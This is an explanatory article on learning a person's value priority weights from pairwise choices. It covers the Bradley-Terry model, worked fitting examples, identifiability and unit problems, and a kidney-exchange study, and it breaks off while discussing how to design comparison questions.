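# Learning which values matter most from pairwise comparisons of options and trajectories

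## Values, priority weights and comparisons

Learning value priorities from pairwise comparisons means estimating how much each of several values matters to a person from the choices they make between two options at a time. The options may be routes to work, medical treatments or government policies. When one option does better on safety and the other on sustainability, the choice is evidence about which value the person cares about more. Survey researchers have long asked people to rate or rank values to describe what they believe. Computer scientists took up the problem because they want software that can act on a particular user's priorities, and designers who write such priorities into a program by hand easily get them wrong.

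### What the terms mean

A value is a named good, such as safety or sustainability, that an option can promote or demote. The same name can mean different things. Fairness in a team, for example, may mean that everyone gives and takes in balance or that everyone carries the same workload, and a rota can do well on one reading and badly on the other. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a value as a label and define its meaning separately, through a function that gives every option a number. This number, the option's alignment score, expresses how far the option promotes the value. The alignment scores for all the values together make up the grounding, which gives each value its meaning in a particular domain.

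Priority weights are non-negative numbers, one per value, that fix how much each alignment score counts in the person's overall preference. Write A₁(x), …, Aₘ(x) for the alignment scores of option x on m values and w₁, …, wₘ for the weights. The option's total is then

S(x) = w₁A₁(x) + w₂A₂(x) + … + wₘAₘ(x),

and the person prefers whichever option has the higher total. Only the ratios of the weights matter here. Weights of 2 and 1 order every pair of options exactly as weights of 2/3 and 1/3 do, so researchers usually rescale them to sum to 1. The preference order over options that results, ties included, is the person's value system.

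Because no weight can be negative, the formula can represent a person who is indifferent to a value, but not one who wants less of it for its own sake. Because the formula adds the weighted values, a large enough gain on one value can make up for a loss on any other value with a positive weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that this is restrictive. They claim only that a weighted sum may reproduce the outcome of people's deliberation closely enough to be useful, not that people deliberate this way.

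Writers on the subject use "priorities" and "value system" loosely, and "priority ordering" can refer to a ranking of value names (efficiency above sustainability), a set of weights that also shows how much more one value matters than another, or a ranking of the options themselves (the highway above the city streets). Using "priority ordering" only for the ranking of value names and "value system" only for the ranking of options is clearer, since neither ranking determines the other. Sorting the weights gives the priority ordering, and combining the weights with the grounding gives the value system. Recovering the weights from either ranking is harder, because many different sets of weights produce the same ranking of names, and many can produce the same ranking of a given handful of options.

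### Two routes and one driver

An example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues shows how these objects differ. A driver can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower highway route that uses much less fuel. The two values are efficiency, measured as negative travel time, and sustainability, measured as negative fuel cost, so scores closer to zero are better. The driver considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability.

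| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | -1.8 | -2.0 | -5.6 |
| Highway | -2.1 | -1.2 | -5.4 |

The driver chooses the highway, although it is the worse route on the value this driver ranks first. An onlooker who concluded from the choice of the greener route that the driver ranks sustainability first would have the priority order reversed.

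By taking the highway, the driver gives up 0.3 on efficiency and gains 0.8 on sustainability. That is a good trade for anyone whose weight on efficiency is less than 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times their weight on sustainability. This includes our driver, whose ratio is 2, as well as someone who weighs the two equally and someone who cares only about sustainability. From this choice, the onlooker could have ruled out only people who weigh efficiency more than about 2.7 times as heavily as sustainability.

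The opposite choice would have been more informative. If the driver had taken the city route, the ratio would have to be above 2.7, so efficiency would come first, assuming the driver made no mistake and the units of time and fuel are fixed (the weights depend on those units). How informative an answer is therefore depends on the amounts at stake as well as on which option the person picks. Suppose the same driver must also choose between the city route and a third road that scores -2.1 on efficiency and -1.6 on sustainability. Compared with the city route, the third road gives up 0.3 on efficiency and gains only 0.4 on sustainability. The totals are -5.6 for the city route and -5.8 for the third road, so the driver stays in the city. Together, the two answers put the ratio somewhere between 1.3 and 2.7, which means that efficiency ranks first. Neither the choice of the highway nor any other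 single choice of the road that scores better on sustainability could have established that ranking.

Some researchers instead assume a strict hierarchy, in which a person decides by the most important value and turns to the next one only to break ties. Under this assumption, a driver who puts efficiency first takes the city route whenever it is faster, however much fuel it wastes. This driver and the one described earlier would both rank efficiency above sustainability if asked, but they can choose different routes.

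### Overall and single-value comparisons

The example assumed that the alignment scores were known. Often they aren't, and a researcher then needs two kinds of comparison. An overall comparison records which of two options a person prefers, all values considered. A single-value comparison records which option does better by one named value, such as which of two routes is more sustainable, regardless of which one the person would take. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) keep the two kinds in separate datasets and code every answer as 1, 0 or, for a tie, 0.5. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) instead give each pair one overall answer and one answer per value.

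Single-value comparisons provide information about the grounding but not the weights. For example, a driver who doesn't care about fuel use can still agree that the highway uses less fuel. If people understand a value in roughly the same way, a researcher can pool their single-value answers, or collect them from experts, and reuse the result for everybody. All three of these papers assume such a near-consensus and cite medicine as an example, where terms like autonomy and beneficence have fairly settled meanings. The assumption may fail in a multicultural society. If it does, two people who seem to disagree about priorities may only disagree about what a word means.

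Overall comparisons provide the information about weights, but only when combined with a grounding. Without one, a researcher who knows that somebody prefers the highway cannot yet infer anything about that person's values. Even with a grounding, the inference can be wrong if the list of values omits one that influenced the choice. If the driver took the highway because city traffic is unpleasant, and comfort is not on the list, a model will attribute the choice to sustainability.

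Another difficulty is that a plain single-value answer, such as "the highway is more sustainable", gives only the direction of a difference, but the driver's decision depended on 0.8 being so much larger than 0.3. In their 2026 paper on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore ask for graded answers, between 0 and 1, that express how much better one option does by the value. For people who cannot judge this finely, the paper suggests computing the grade from their ratings of both options on a short scale.

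### Why not simply ask, or watch?

The obvious alternative is to ask people how important each value is to them. *Using Personal Values to Understand the Motivational Basis of Amity Goal Orientation* describes the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard questionnaire that uses a nine-point scale from -1, "opposed to my principles", to 7, "of supreme importance". Ratings are quick to give and easy to analyse, but nearly everyone approves of nearly every value. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* notes that respondents place most items between "somewhat important" and "very important", which leaves few differences by which to rank the values. Subtracting each person's average rating corrects for people who rate everything highly, but it cannot separate two values that a person rated equally.

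Forced choices separate values by importance. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) compared paired comparisons with rating scales in a survey experiment on liberal democracy. The paired comparisons took respondents longer but gave more reliable measures with better construct validity (roughly, they behaved more as a measure of the intended thing should). In *The measurement of values in surveys*, Alwin and Krosnick compared ratings with rankings in data from the 1980 General Social Survey, a large American poll. The two methods gave a similar order of values for the population but a different picture of how individuals differ. The choice of method therefore matters more for estimating one person's weights than for estimating a population's order of values.

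A forced choice can also make people state a preference they don't have. Jacoby (2011), in *Measuring Value Choices*, looked for signs of this by having Americans choose repeatedly among five value names: freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality. Respondents saw each of the ten possible pairs three times. Of the 812 people who finished, 83.5% gave the same answer all three times on at least five of the pairs, but nobody did so on all ten. For about 70%, the majority choices formed a ranking without cycles or ties, so most people seem to have something like an order, though a sizeable minority may not. Jacoby also had respondents rank the five names outright in a second wave some weeks later. That much shorter task predicted party identification better than the pairwise choices had. However, Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling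 method is more reliable than ranking*, found that people who repeatedly picked the most and least important value from small sets reproduced their own answers better on a second try than people who ranked all ten values at once.

These studies share a weakness with ratings because they compare value names in the abstract. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that direct questions about values tend to produce incomplete and hypothetical answers, which do not match what people do. Priorities also depend on context. A person may generally put freedom above safety but reverse the two during a pandemic. Comparisons between concrete options help with the lack of context, because the options provide one. They help less with the problem of hypothetical answers, because a choice between two imaginary routes is still hypothetical, though more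 specific.

Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's goals from observed behaviour, avoids relying on hypothetical answers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conjecture that behavioural data are relatively easy to collect, whereas comparisons take up human experts' time. But behaviour doesn't fully reveal preferences. They give the example of a person who can take actions a, b or c and always takes a. This behaviour fits any scoring that ranks a highest, so it doesn't show whether the person prefers b or c, which a single question comparing the two would reveal.

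It is also hard to tell priorities from competence by watching behaviour. A driver on a slow road may want to save fuel or may have missed a turn, and Liscio and colleagues cite the criticism that no method can estimate both a person's rationality and their values from actions alone. Comparisons contain mistakes too, but a questioner can repeat a question, and can construct a pair in which two values conflict even if they nearly always go together in daily life. Neither behaviour nor comparisons reveal the person's reasons. Liscio (2025), in *Value preferences estimation and disambiguation in hybrid participatory systems*, observes that citizens' choices and stated motivations do not always agree, and proposes that software agents go back to the participants to resolve the difference.

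The 2026 paper on individual agents uses single-value comparisons to learn the grounding and then observed behaviour to learn each agent's weights, while the two papers on societies use comparisons for both.

### Where the task sits, and its steps

Liscio and colleagues divide value inference into identification (finding which values are relevant to a decision), estimation (finding how each person prioritises them) and aggregation (determining what those priorities imply for the group). Fitting priority weights to one person's comparisons is estimation. In their paper on sequential decisions, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that this division omits learning what the values mean in the domain, which is the purpose of single-value comparisons.

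Errors in one part show up in another. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen, Amber, whose estimated priorities in an online consultation on pandemic rules are far from the group's. Her priorities may really differ, but it may also be that the list of values missed what she cares about, the system misread her votes, or the group's priorities summarize its members poorly. Researchers also disagree about whether aggregation should produce a single consensus; *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) computes several, for different groups.

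For a single person, and then for many, the procedure runs as follows.

1. List the values that bear on the decision.
2. Ground them in the domain, either by measuring features of the options, such as travel time, or by fitting alignment scores to single-value comparisons.
3. Assemble pairs of options on which the values conflict, and ask for overall comparisons.
4. Fit the priority weights with a model of choice, usually the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference of their scores.
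5. Use the current estimate to pick the next pair, and stop when new answers barely move the weights.
6. Check the weights against answers kept out of the fit, and look for signs that no single set of weights can account for the person's choices.
7. Read off the priority ordering, and only then compare or combine people.

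## Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to choices between options

The driver in the two-route example always takes the route with the higher total, but real people are less consistent, as Jacoby's repeated questions showed. If a researcher treats each answer as a strict constraint on the weights, two contradictory answers rule out every possible set of weights. In a statistical model of choice, the totals determine only the probability of each answer, so an occasional reversal counts as noise.

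### The model and where it comes from

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option x a positive number π(x), its strength. The chance that x wins a comparison with y is its share of their combined strength:

P(x over y) = π(x) / (π(x) + π(y)).

An option of strength 3 beats an option of strength 1 three times in four. The odds are 3 to 1, which is the ratio of the strengths. Taking natural logarithms, with S(x) = log π(x) as the option's score, turns the ratio into a difference:

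log [P(x over y) / P(y over x)] = S(x) − S(y),

or, solved for the probability,

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S(x) − S(y)))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one option scores higher, its chance of being chosen is 73% with a lead of 1, 88% with a lead of 2, and 95% with a lead of 3.

Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley-Terry model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to derive it. Two of them concern what the model assumes about the person choosing.

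One derivation of the Bradley-Terry model comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone (1927) supposed that each thing a person inspects, such as a specimen of handwriting, produces a reaction, and that the difference between two reactions on a given occasion makes one specimen seem better. In modern notation, the person perceives each option x as its score S(x) plus a random error, and picks whichever option seems better at the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, the result is the model now named after Thurstone. If they follow the Gumbel distribution, which is slightly skewed, the result is exactly Bradley-Terry. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two models usually fit data almost equally well, so a researcher can reasonably choose Bradley-Terry for its simpler algebra.

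The other is an axiom that Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. It holds that the relative chance of picking x over y does not depend on which other options are available, and it implies that every option has a strength of the kind above. In a well-known counterexample, a commuter who is equally likely to take the car or a red bus is also offered a blue bus that differs only in color. Under the axiom, the chance of taking the car must fall from a half to a third, but most people would expect it to stay near a half. This problem does not arise when people compare only two options at a time, but it matters when someone uses weights fitted to pairs to predict a choice among three or more options.

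### From scores to priority weights

So far every option has a free-standing score. Fitting such scores to a driver's choices would show how much the driver likes the highway, but not why. To learn about values, the researcher replaces the free score with the weighted sum of alignment scores, S(x) = w₁A₁(x) + … + wₘAₘ(x). The difference that drives the choice is then

S(x) − S(y) = w₁d₁ + … + wₘdₘ, where dᵢ = Aᵢ(x) − Aᵢ(y).

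The log-odds of an answer are now a weighted sum of known differences, where only the weights are unknown. This is logistic regression, the standard method for explaining a yes-or-no outcome, and any statistics package can fit it. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model* credits A. Springall with this version, in which log strengths are linear in measured attributes. Market researchers use the same model to estimate how much buyers care about each feature of a product.

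The substitution greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Scoring a hundred routes separately means estimating 99 free score differences, while scoring them on two values means estimating only two weights, and every answer about any pair of routes adds information about both. The fitted weights can also be used to predict choices between routes that nobody has compared. However, this approach requires the extra assumption that the listed values account for everything systematic in the choice.

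The driver's city route scores 0.3 higher than the highway on efficiency and 0.8 lower on sustainability. With weights of 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability, the city route's total is 0.2 lower, so the driver takes the highway 55% of the time. With weights of 20 and 10, the total is 2 lower and the driver takes the highway 88% of the time. When choices were free of error, multiplying both weights by ten did not change the driver's choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, the ratio of the weights still describes the driver's priorities, and their overall size describes how consistently the driver acts on them.

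The regression should normally have no intercept (a constant added to the log-odds), since a person choosing between two identical options should pick each half the time. A fitted intercept far from zero would suggest that people favour whichever option comes first on the screen.

### The likelihood and how to maximise it

Suppose a person has answered n comparisons. For comparison k, let yₖ be 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 if they chose the second, let dₖ be the list of differences in alignment score, and let pₖ be the probability that the weights w give to the first option. The likelihood of w is the probability of the whole set of answers if w were true. Its logarithm is

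ℓ(w) = Σₖ [yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ)],

and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the w that makes this as large as possible. Adding up the terms in this way assumes that the answers are independent, given the options. A respondent who answers the fifth question so as to look consistent with the fourth violates the assumption.

To find the maximum, look at how ℓ changes as weight i grows:

∂ℓ/∂wᵢ = Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ) dₖᵢ.

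Each answer pushes the weight in proportion to how surprising it was (yₖ − pₖ) and to how much the options differed on the value (dₖᵢ). If somebody unexpectedly picks a much safer option, the weight on safety goes up. At the maximum the pushes cancel out. The function ℓ has no false peaks, so a computer can start anywhere and climb. Newton's method, the usual choice, sets the length of each step by the curvature of ℓ, which is given by the Fisher information matrix

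I(w) = Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) dₖdₖᵀ.

The diagonal of this matrix's inverse, evaluated at the estimate, also gives approximate variances for the weights, and their square roots are the standard errors. The approximation requires many answers. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, warn that surveys often have too few because of cost and tired respondents.

The formula allows negative weights, but priority weights cannot be negative. A researcher can restrict the search to non-negative values, so that a weight that would have been negative ends up at zero. The unrestricted fit is worth checking first, because a clearly negative weight on sustainability may mean that someone coded the fuel scores backwards, or that the greener routes share some drawback missing from the list of values.

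### A fit by hand

Suppose a person chooses between options that promote two values. In 100 comparisons, the first option is one unit better than the second on the first value and one unit worse on the second value, a difference of (1, −1), and the person picks it 73 times. In another 100 comparisons, the difference is (1, −2), and the person picks the first option 50 times.

The observed log-odds are log(73/27) = 0.995 for the first kind of pair and log(50/50) = 0 for the second. The model sets these equal to the weighted differences:

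w₁ − w₂ = 0.995
w₁ − 2w₂ = 0

Subtracting the second line from the first gives w₂ = 0.995, so w₁ = 1.99. The first value counts twice as much per unit as the second. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

Newton's method converges quickly. Starting from weights of zero, where every probability is one half, it reaches 1.84 and 0.92 after one step and 1.99 and 0.99 after two. With two kinds of pair and two weights, some set of weights matches both percentages exactly, so the fit doesn't require a computer. With more kinds of pair there is usually no exact match, and a computer is needed to find the maximum-likelihood weights, which make the observed choices most probable. Maximum likelihood also works when no pair occurs twice and there are therefore no percentages to convert to log-odds.

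The variance of an observed log-odds is roughly one over the number of choices for the first option plus one over the number for the second. That gives 1/73 + 1/27 = 0.051 for the first kind of pair and 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.040 for the second. Since w₂ is the first log-odds minus the second, its variance is the sum of the two variances, 0.091. Since w₁ is twice the first log-odds, minus the second, its variance is 4 × 0.051 + 0.040, or 0.243. The difference w₁ − w₂ is the first log-odds, with variance 0.051.

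| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first value | 1.99 | 0.49 | 1.02 to 2.96 |
| Weight on the second value | 0.995 | 0.30 | 0.40 to 1.59 |
| First weight minus second | 0.995 | 0.23 | 0.55 to 1.44 |

The order of the two values is clear, even though the weights in the first two rows are imprecise and their intervals overlap. The difference between the weights, in the third row, is more than four standard errors from zero. The errors in the two weights are strongly correlated (at 0.95), so if the true weight on the first value is lower than 1.99, the true weight on the second is very probably lower than 0.995 as well, and the first is still larger. Judging the order therefore requires the standard error of the difference, which the separate standard errors do not provide.

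The ratio of the weights falls in between, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 2.8. This gives the first value a share of between 63% and 74%. The uncertainty in the table is therefore mostly about how sharply the person chooses and less about their priorities.

Two weights can fit two percentages exactly, so checking the model requires new comparisons. For pairs that differ by (1, −3), the model predicts log-odds of 1.99 − 3 × 0.995, or about −0.995, so the person should pick the first option about 27 times in 100. If they picked it 45 times, that would suggest the weighted sum is wrong for this person, perhaps because they stop caring about the second value once it is bad enough.

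### What no number of answers can determine

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Several quantities in the model are not identifiable, and asking more people the same questions does not change that.

The choice probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every option's score leaves them unchanged. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ways to fix the zero point, either setting one option's score to zero or making all the scores sum to zero. The choice of zero doesn't affect priority weights, since measuring travel time from a different starting point leaves the differences between options unchanged. However, comparisons cannot show whether a person finds any of the options acceptable, because someone can clearly prefer the highway to the city and detest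 both.

A more serious problem arises when all the pairs differ in the same proportion. Suppose the researcher in the worked example had asked only about pairs that differ by (1, −1). The answers would show that w₁ exceeds w₂ by about 1, which settles the order, but weights of 2 and 1, of 5 and 4, or of 1 and 0 would all fit equally well. If the researcher had asked only about pairs that differ by (1, −2), the even split would fit both a person with weights of 2 and 1 and a person who tosses a coin. In general, the differences have to point in as many independent directions as there are values, and no weight can be estimated for a value on which the options never differ.

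Free-standing scores are comparable only between options that a chain of comparisons connects. If some questions compare roads with each other and others compare train lines, but no question compares a road with a train line, the answers don't determine how the trains rank relative to the roads. Weights can avoid this problem because all the options share them. Li and Xu give an example with four options that score (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) on two values. Comparing the first with the second and the third with the fourth leaves the two pairs unconnected, but the differences within the pairs point in independent directions, which is enough to identify both weights.

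The approaches can be combined by giving each option a leftover score for whatever the listed values miss, such as comfort on the highway. But if each option's alignment scores are the same in every comparison, changes in the leftover scores can offset any change in the weights, so the choices alone can't determine the weights. Fang and colleagues make this point about fixed attributes in general. To estimate the weights, the researcher has to add a restriction, such as requiring the leftover scores to be uncorrelated with the alignment scores, and the estimates depend on which restriction is chosen.

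Even when the weights are identifiable, a set of answers may give no finite estimate of them. In the first section, a driver preferred the highway to the city route and the city route to a third road. Weights of 2 and 1 agree with both answers but give each only a 55% chance. Weights of 20 and 10 give each an 88% chance, and larger weights in the same ratio fit even better, so the likelihood never reaches a maximum. Statisticians call this separation. A perfectly consistent respondent always causes it, even though their answers are the easiest to interpret. For free-standing scores, Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a finite maximum exists exactly when, for every split of the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten some option in the other. An option that wins every comparison violates this condition, and its estimated score grows without limit.

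Researchers deal with separation by adding a penalty on very large weights to the likelihood. Ridge regression subtracts a multiple of the squared weights, a Bayesian prior does much the same, and Firth's correction removes most of the bias that maximum likelihood has in small samples. If somebody picks the same option in all ten repetitions of one question, maximum likelihood puts the log-odds at infinity. Firth's correction here is equivalent to adding half an answer to each side, so it gives log(10.5/0.5), or about 3. That estimate is sensible, but its size comes largely from the correction. Li and Xu object to all such remedies on these grounds, since a finite estimate does not prove that the data were informative. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan instead use graph theory to work out what an experiment establishes when some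 of the estimates are infinite.

The last limit concerns choice noise. With an explicit noise scale σ the model reads

log-odds of x over y = (w₁d₁ + … + wₘdₘ) / σ.

Doubling all the weights and the noise σ leaves every probability unchanged, so the answers determine only each weight divided by σ. Fitting software automatically sets σ to 1. If one person's fitted weights are 4 and 2 and another's are 2 and 1, the first may care more about everything or may have answered more carefully. Rescaling each person's weights to sum to 1 removes this ambiguity and leaves only the relative priorities, which are the same for these two people.

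### Units can reverse the ordering

Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 does not remove their dependence on the units of the alignment scores. In the worked example, suppose the second value is sustainability and the researcher records it in units three times as large. The differences become (1, −1/3) and (1, −2/3). The person's answers and the predicted probabilities stay the same, but the weight on sustainability triples from 0.995 to 2.98. It is now larger than the weight on the first value, 1.99, so the change of units has reversed the priority ordering.

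Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that their weighted sums depend on the units of measurement. The warning applies even more to a ranking of value names, because it leaves out the units. For example, "Efficiency matters more than sustainability" is incomplete without the amounts of efficiency and sustainability being compared.

A common remedy is to standardise each value to run from 0 for the worst option under consideration to 1 for the best. A weight then measures how much a person cares about going from worst to best on that value. If the options in the worked example span 2 units of the first value and 6 of the second, the standardised weights are 2 × 1.99 = 3.98 and 6 × 0.995 = 5.97. The second value therefore matters more across its full range, although one unit of it matters half as much as one unit of the first.

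Standardised weights depend on which options are in the set. If someone adds an option that scores badly enough on the first value to widen that value's range from 2 units to 8, its standardised weight rises to 15.9 and it returns to the top, again without any change in the person. Dividing by each score's standard deviation instead of its range is less sensitive to a single extreme option, but the weights still depend on the set. It is probably safest to choose the ranges beforehand from what can realistically happen in the domain, keep them fixed for every respondent, and publish them with the weights. For two values, it may be clearer to report the rate of exchange instead of an ordering, such as how many litres of fuel a person would burn to save ten minutes.

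Some comparisons between people avoid the problem. If the ratio of the efficiency weight to the sustainability weight is 2 for one driver and 1 for another, the first gives relatively more importance to efficiency whatever the units, because changing the units multiplies both ratios by the same factor. This holds only if both drivers' weights refer to the same grounding.

When the alignment scores themselves come from single-value comparisons, their units are easy to overlook. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to answers about which route is more sustainable measures sustainability relative to the noise in those answers. If people judge fuel use consistently and safety erratically, the sustainability scores will be widely spread and the safety scores bunched together. Sustainability will then get a small weight and safety a large one to compensate for the difference in spread, not because people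 care more about safety.

Standardising also cannot fix a score with the wrong shape. If the first ten minutes of delay hardly bother a driver and the next ten bother them a lot, no single weight on minutes will work. Li and Xu show that a researcher can still use the regression in such cases by dividing the score's range into segments and giving each segment its own weight. The weights must sum to 1, so that they trace a bent line from the worst level to the best.

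### Checking that the odds multiply

Before trusting any weights, a researcher can check whether the answers fit a Bradley-Terry model at all. The model makes a strong prediction about chains of comparisons. Since the odds of x over y are π(x)/π(y), and the odds of y over z are π(y)/π(z), multiplying them cancels the middle option:

odds(x over y) × odds(y over z) = odds(x over z).

According to Hamilton and colleagues, I. J. Good took this property as an axiom in 1955 and derived the model from it. The property doesn't depend on any list of values or any grounding, so we can use it to test whether each option has a single strength separately from whether that strength comes from a weighted sum.

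An invented example from Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, can serve as a demonstration. A hundred people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, for each pair among three patients. They pick a over b 63 times, b over c 58 times and a over c 72 times. Zermelo's method for fitting the strengths starts from equal values and repeatedly replaces each patient's strength with

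(number of wins) / Σ (number of comparisons with each opponent) / (own strength + opponent's strength).

If we rescale a's strength to 1 after each round, the first round gives strengths of 1.00, 0.70 and 0.52 for a, b and c. The second gives 1.00, 0.62 and 0.44, and the strengths settle at 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40. At these strengths, each patient's expected number of wins equals the actual number (135 for a, 95 for b and 70 for c). Fang and colleagues describe a newer rearrangement by Mark Newman that usually takes fewer rounds.

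The fitted strengths always satisfy the rule, because 1.00/0.57 times 0.57/0.40 equals 1.00/0.40, or 2.5. Testing the rule therefore means checking whether the raw answers come close to satisfying it.

| Comparison | Times chosen, of 100 | Observed odds | Probability from fitted strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 63 | 1.70 | 0.64 |
| b over c | 58 | 1.38 | 0.59 |
| a over c | 72 | 2.57 | 0.71 |

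The first two observed odds multiply to 2.35, so under the model people should pick a over c about 70 times in 100. They did so 72 times. The gap in log-odds is 0.09, with a standard error of 0.37 (the square root of the summed variances of the three log-odds), so these data show no sign that the model fits poorly.

The test is weak at this sample size, so it was unlikely to detect a significant departure from the model. With the other two results fixed, the count for a over c would have had to be below 55 or above 83 to be significant at the 5% level. A count of 60 would have passed, even though the model predicts that a beats c more often than it beats b. Testing larger samples or many chains together would be more likely to detect a failure.

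### Who should get the kidney?

Freedman and colleagues applied the same method to real answers. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but medically incompatible donors swap donors, and a computer program searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the researchers wanted to break these ties according to the public's view of which patients should have priority.

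The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age led the first list with 80 mentions, against 10 on the second, although the instructions had given it as an example. Aspects of health that people see as within a patient's control, such as diet and drug use, were second with 53 mentions against 5, and general health was third with 44 against 9. Whether the patient had dependents was fourth with 18, and the researchers kept only the top three attributes.

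The main survey reduced each attribute to two levels: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gives eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. In a new group of 289 people, each person judged all 28 pairs in random order, for a total of 8,092 comparisons. Half the respondents saw the profiles in each pair in reversed screen positions, to cancel out any preference for the upper one.

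The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model twice. The direct fit estimated a separate strength for each profile. The attribute fit calculated each profile's strength from its three attributes, which serve as alignment scores here.

| Profile | Direct fit | Attribute fit |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rare drinking, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rare drinking, cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, frequent drinking, healthy | 0.103 | 0.132 |
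| 70, rare drinking, healthy | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, frequent drinking, cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, rare drinking, cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, frequent drinking, healthy | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, frequent drinking, cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

(The published table appears to list the attribute-fit figures by profile number and not by row. The arrangement here is the one in which the attributes multiply correctly.)

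In the attribute fit, being 70 multiplies a patient's strength by 0.089, frequent drinking by 0.132 and cancer by 0.291. The sizes of these factors' logarithms give weights of 2.42, 2.03 and 1.23, so age comes first, drinking second and cancer third. But these weights are for an age gap of forty years, a difference between one drink a month and five a day, and one particular cancer in remission. If the effect of age is the same for every year, a ten-year gap has a weight of only 0.60, and age comes last. The researchers caution that other pairs of health attributes might give different results.

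The direct fit provides a check on the weighted sum. If the attributes added up on the logarithmic scale, the direct strength of a young, frequently drinking patient with cancer would be 0.236 × 0.103, or 0.024. The fitted value is 0.036. All four profiles with more than one drawback are stronger than the product of the strengths for their individual drawbacks, by between 45% and 62%. A second drawback seems to count against a patient somewhat less than the first, though pooling 289 people who disagree might also compress the differences. Both fits rank all eight profiles in the same order.

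The matching program then ran in two stages. The first found the largest possible number of transplants, Q. The second chose, from the solutions with at least Q transplants, the one whose patients had the highest total strength on the direct fit. Freedman and colleagues compared this program with the ordinary one in 20 simulated runs of five years each. Both matched about 62% of the patient-donor pairs overall. The ordinary program matched patients with every profile at about the same rate, whereas the new one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile. Nearly all of the change was in pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

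The researchers also doubted that the strengths were the right weights to use. Strengths of 1.000 and 0.236 mean that people very reliably choose the first profile over the second, not that they consider saving the first patient four times as important. So the researchers reran the simulation with weights that kept the order of the profiles but fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993, and the matches hardly changed.

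That result depends on using the weights only to break ties. The researchers did not let the program trade the number of transplants against the patients' profiles, because no respondent had answered a question about that trade-off. If they had allowed it, the choice of weights would have mattered a great deal. Under the direct strengths, one patient with the top profile outweighs seven patients, one from each remaining profile, whose strengths sum to 0.48, whereas under the equal-step weights those seven outweigh the one by almost seven to one.

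## Designing the pairs and the answer formats

As the kidney survey showed, a fit can recover only the trade-offs the designer put into the questions. The designer first has to decide what people will compare, then which pairs they will see and which answers they may give.

### What to compare

The simplest questions compare two value names, as Jacoby's did. They are quick to read, ten names make only 45 pairs, and the researcher doesn't have to work out how much each option promotes each value. But each respondent has to decide what the names mean.

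Liang and colleagues measured how much the wording of labels affects rankings of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include benevolence, security and power. Respondents judged the importance of the values twice within minutes. Some saw the same labels both times, while others saw names once ("benevolence") and examples the other time ("helpful, honest, forgiving"). Among people who picked the most and least important value from small sets, Kendall's tau between the two orders was 0.82 when the labels stayed the same and 0.41 when they changed. Tau is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, about 91% and 70% of the pairs of values kept their order, respectively. Among people who ranked the whole list, tau fell from 0.55 to 0.31. Benevolence ranked higher when described by examples, whereas security ranked higher as a single word than as "clean, national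 security, social order", so the rankings partly reflect how the values are worded.

A second approach uses options that each stand for one value, such as a plan that only makes streets safer and a plan that only cuts emissions. People find these easier to picture, and the Bradley-Terry strengths of the options rank the values. However, somebody has to decide which value each option stands for, and respondents may not agree. Lee, Soutar and Louviere addressed this in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values* by describing each value with the three items that had most reliably fallen under the right value in 185 previous studies. Even among these items, "social order" fell under security in only 81% of the studies. Choices also depend on how much each plan achieves. Someone who prefers the safety plan may just think it is the better plan of its kind, so a designer needs several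 options of varying size for each value.

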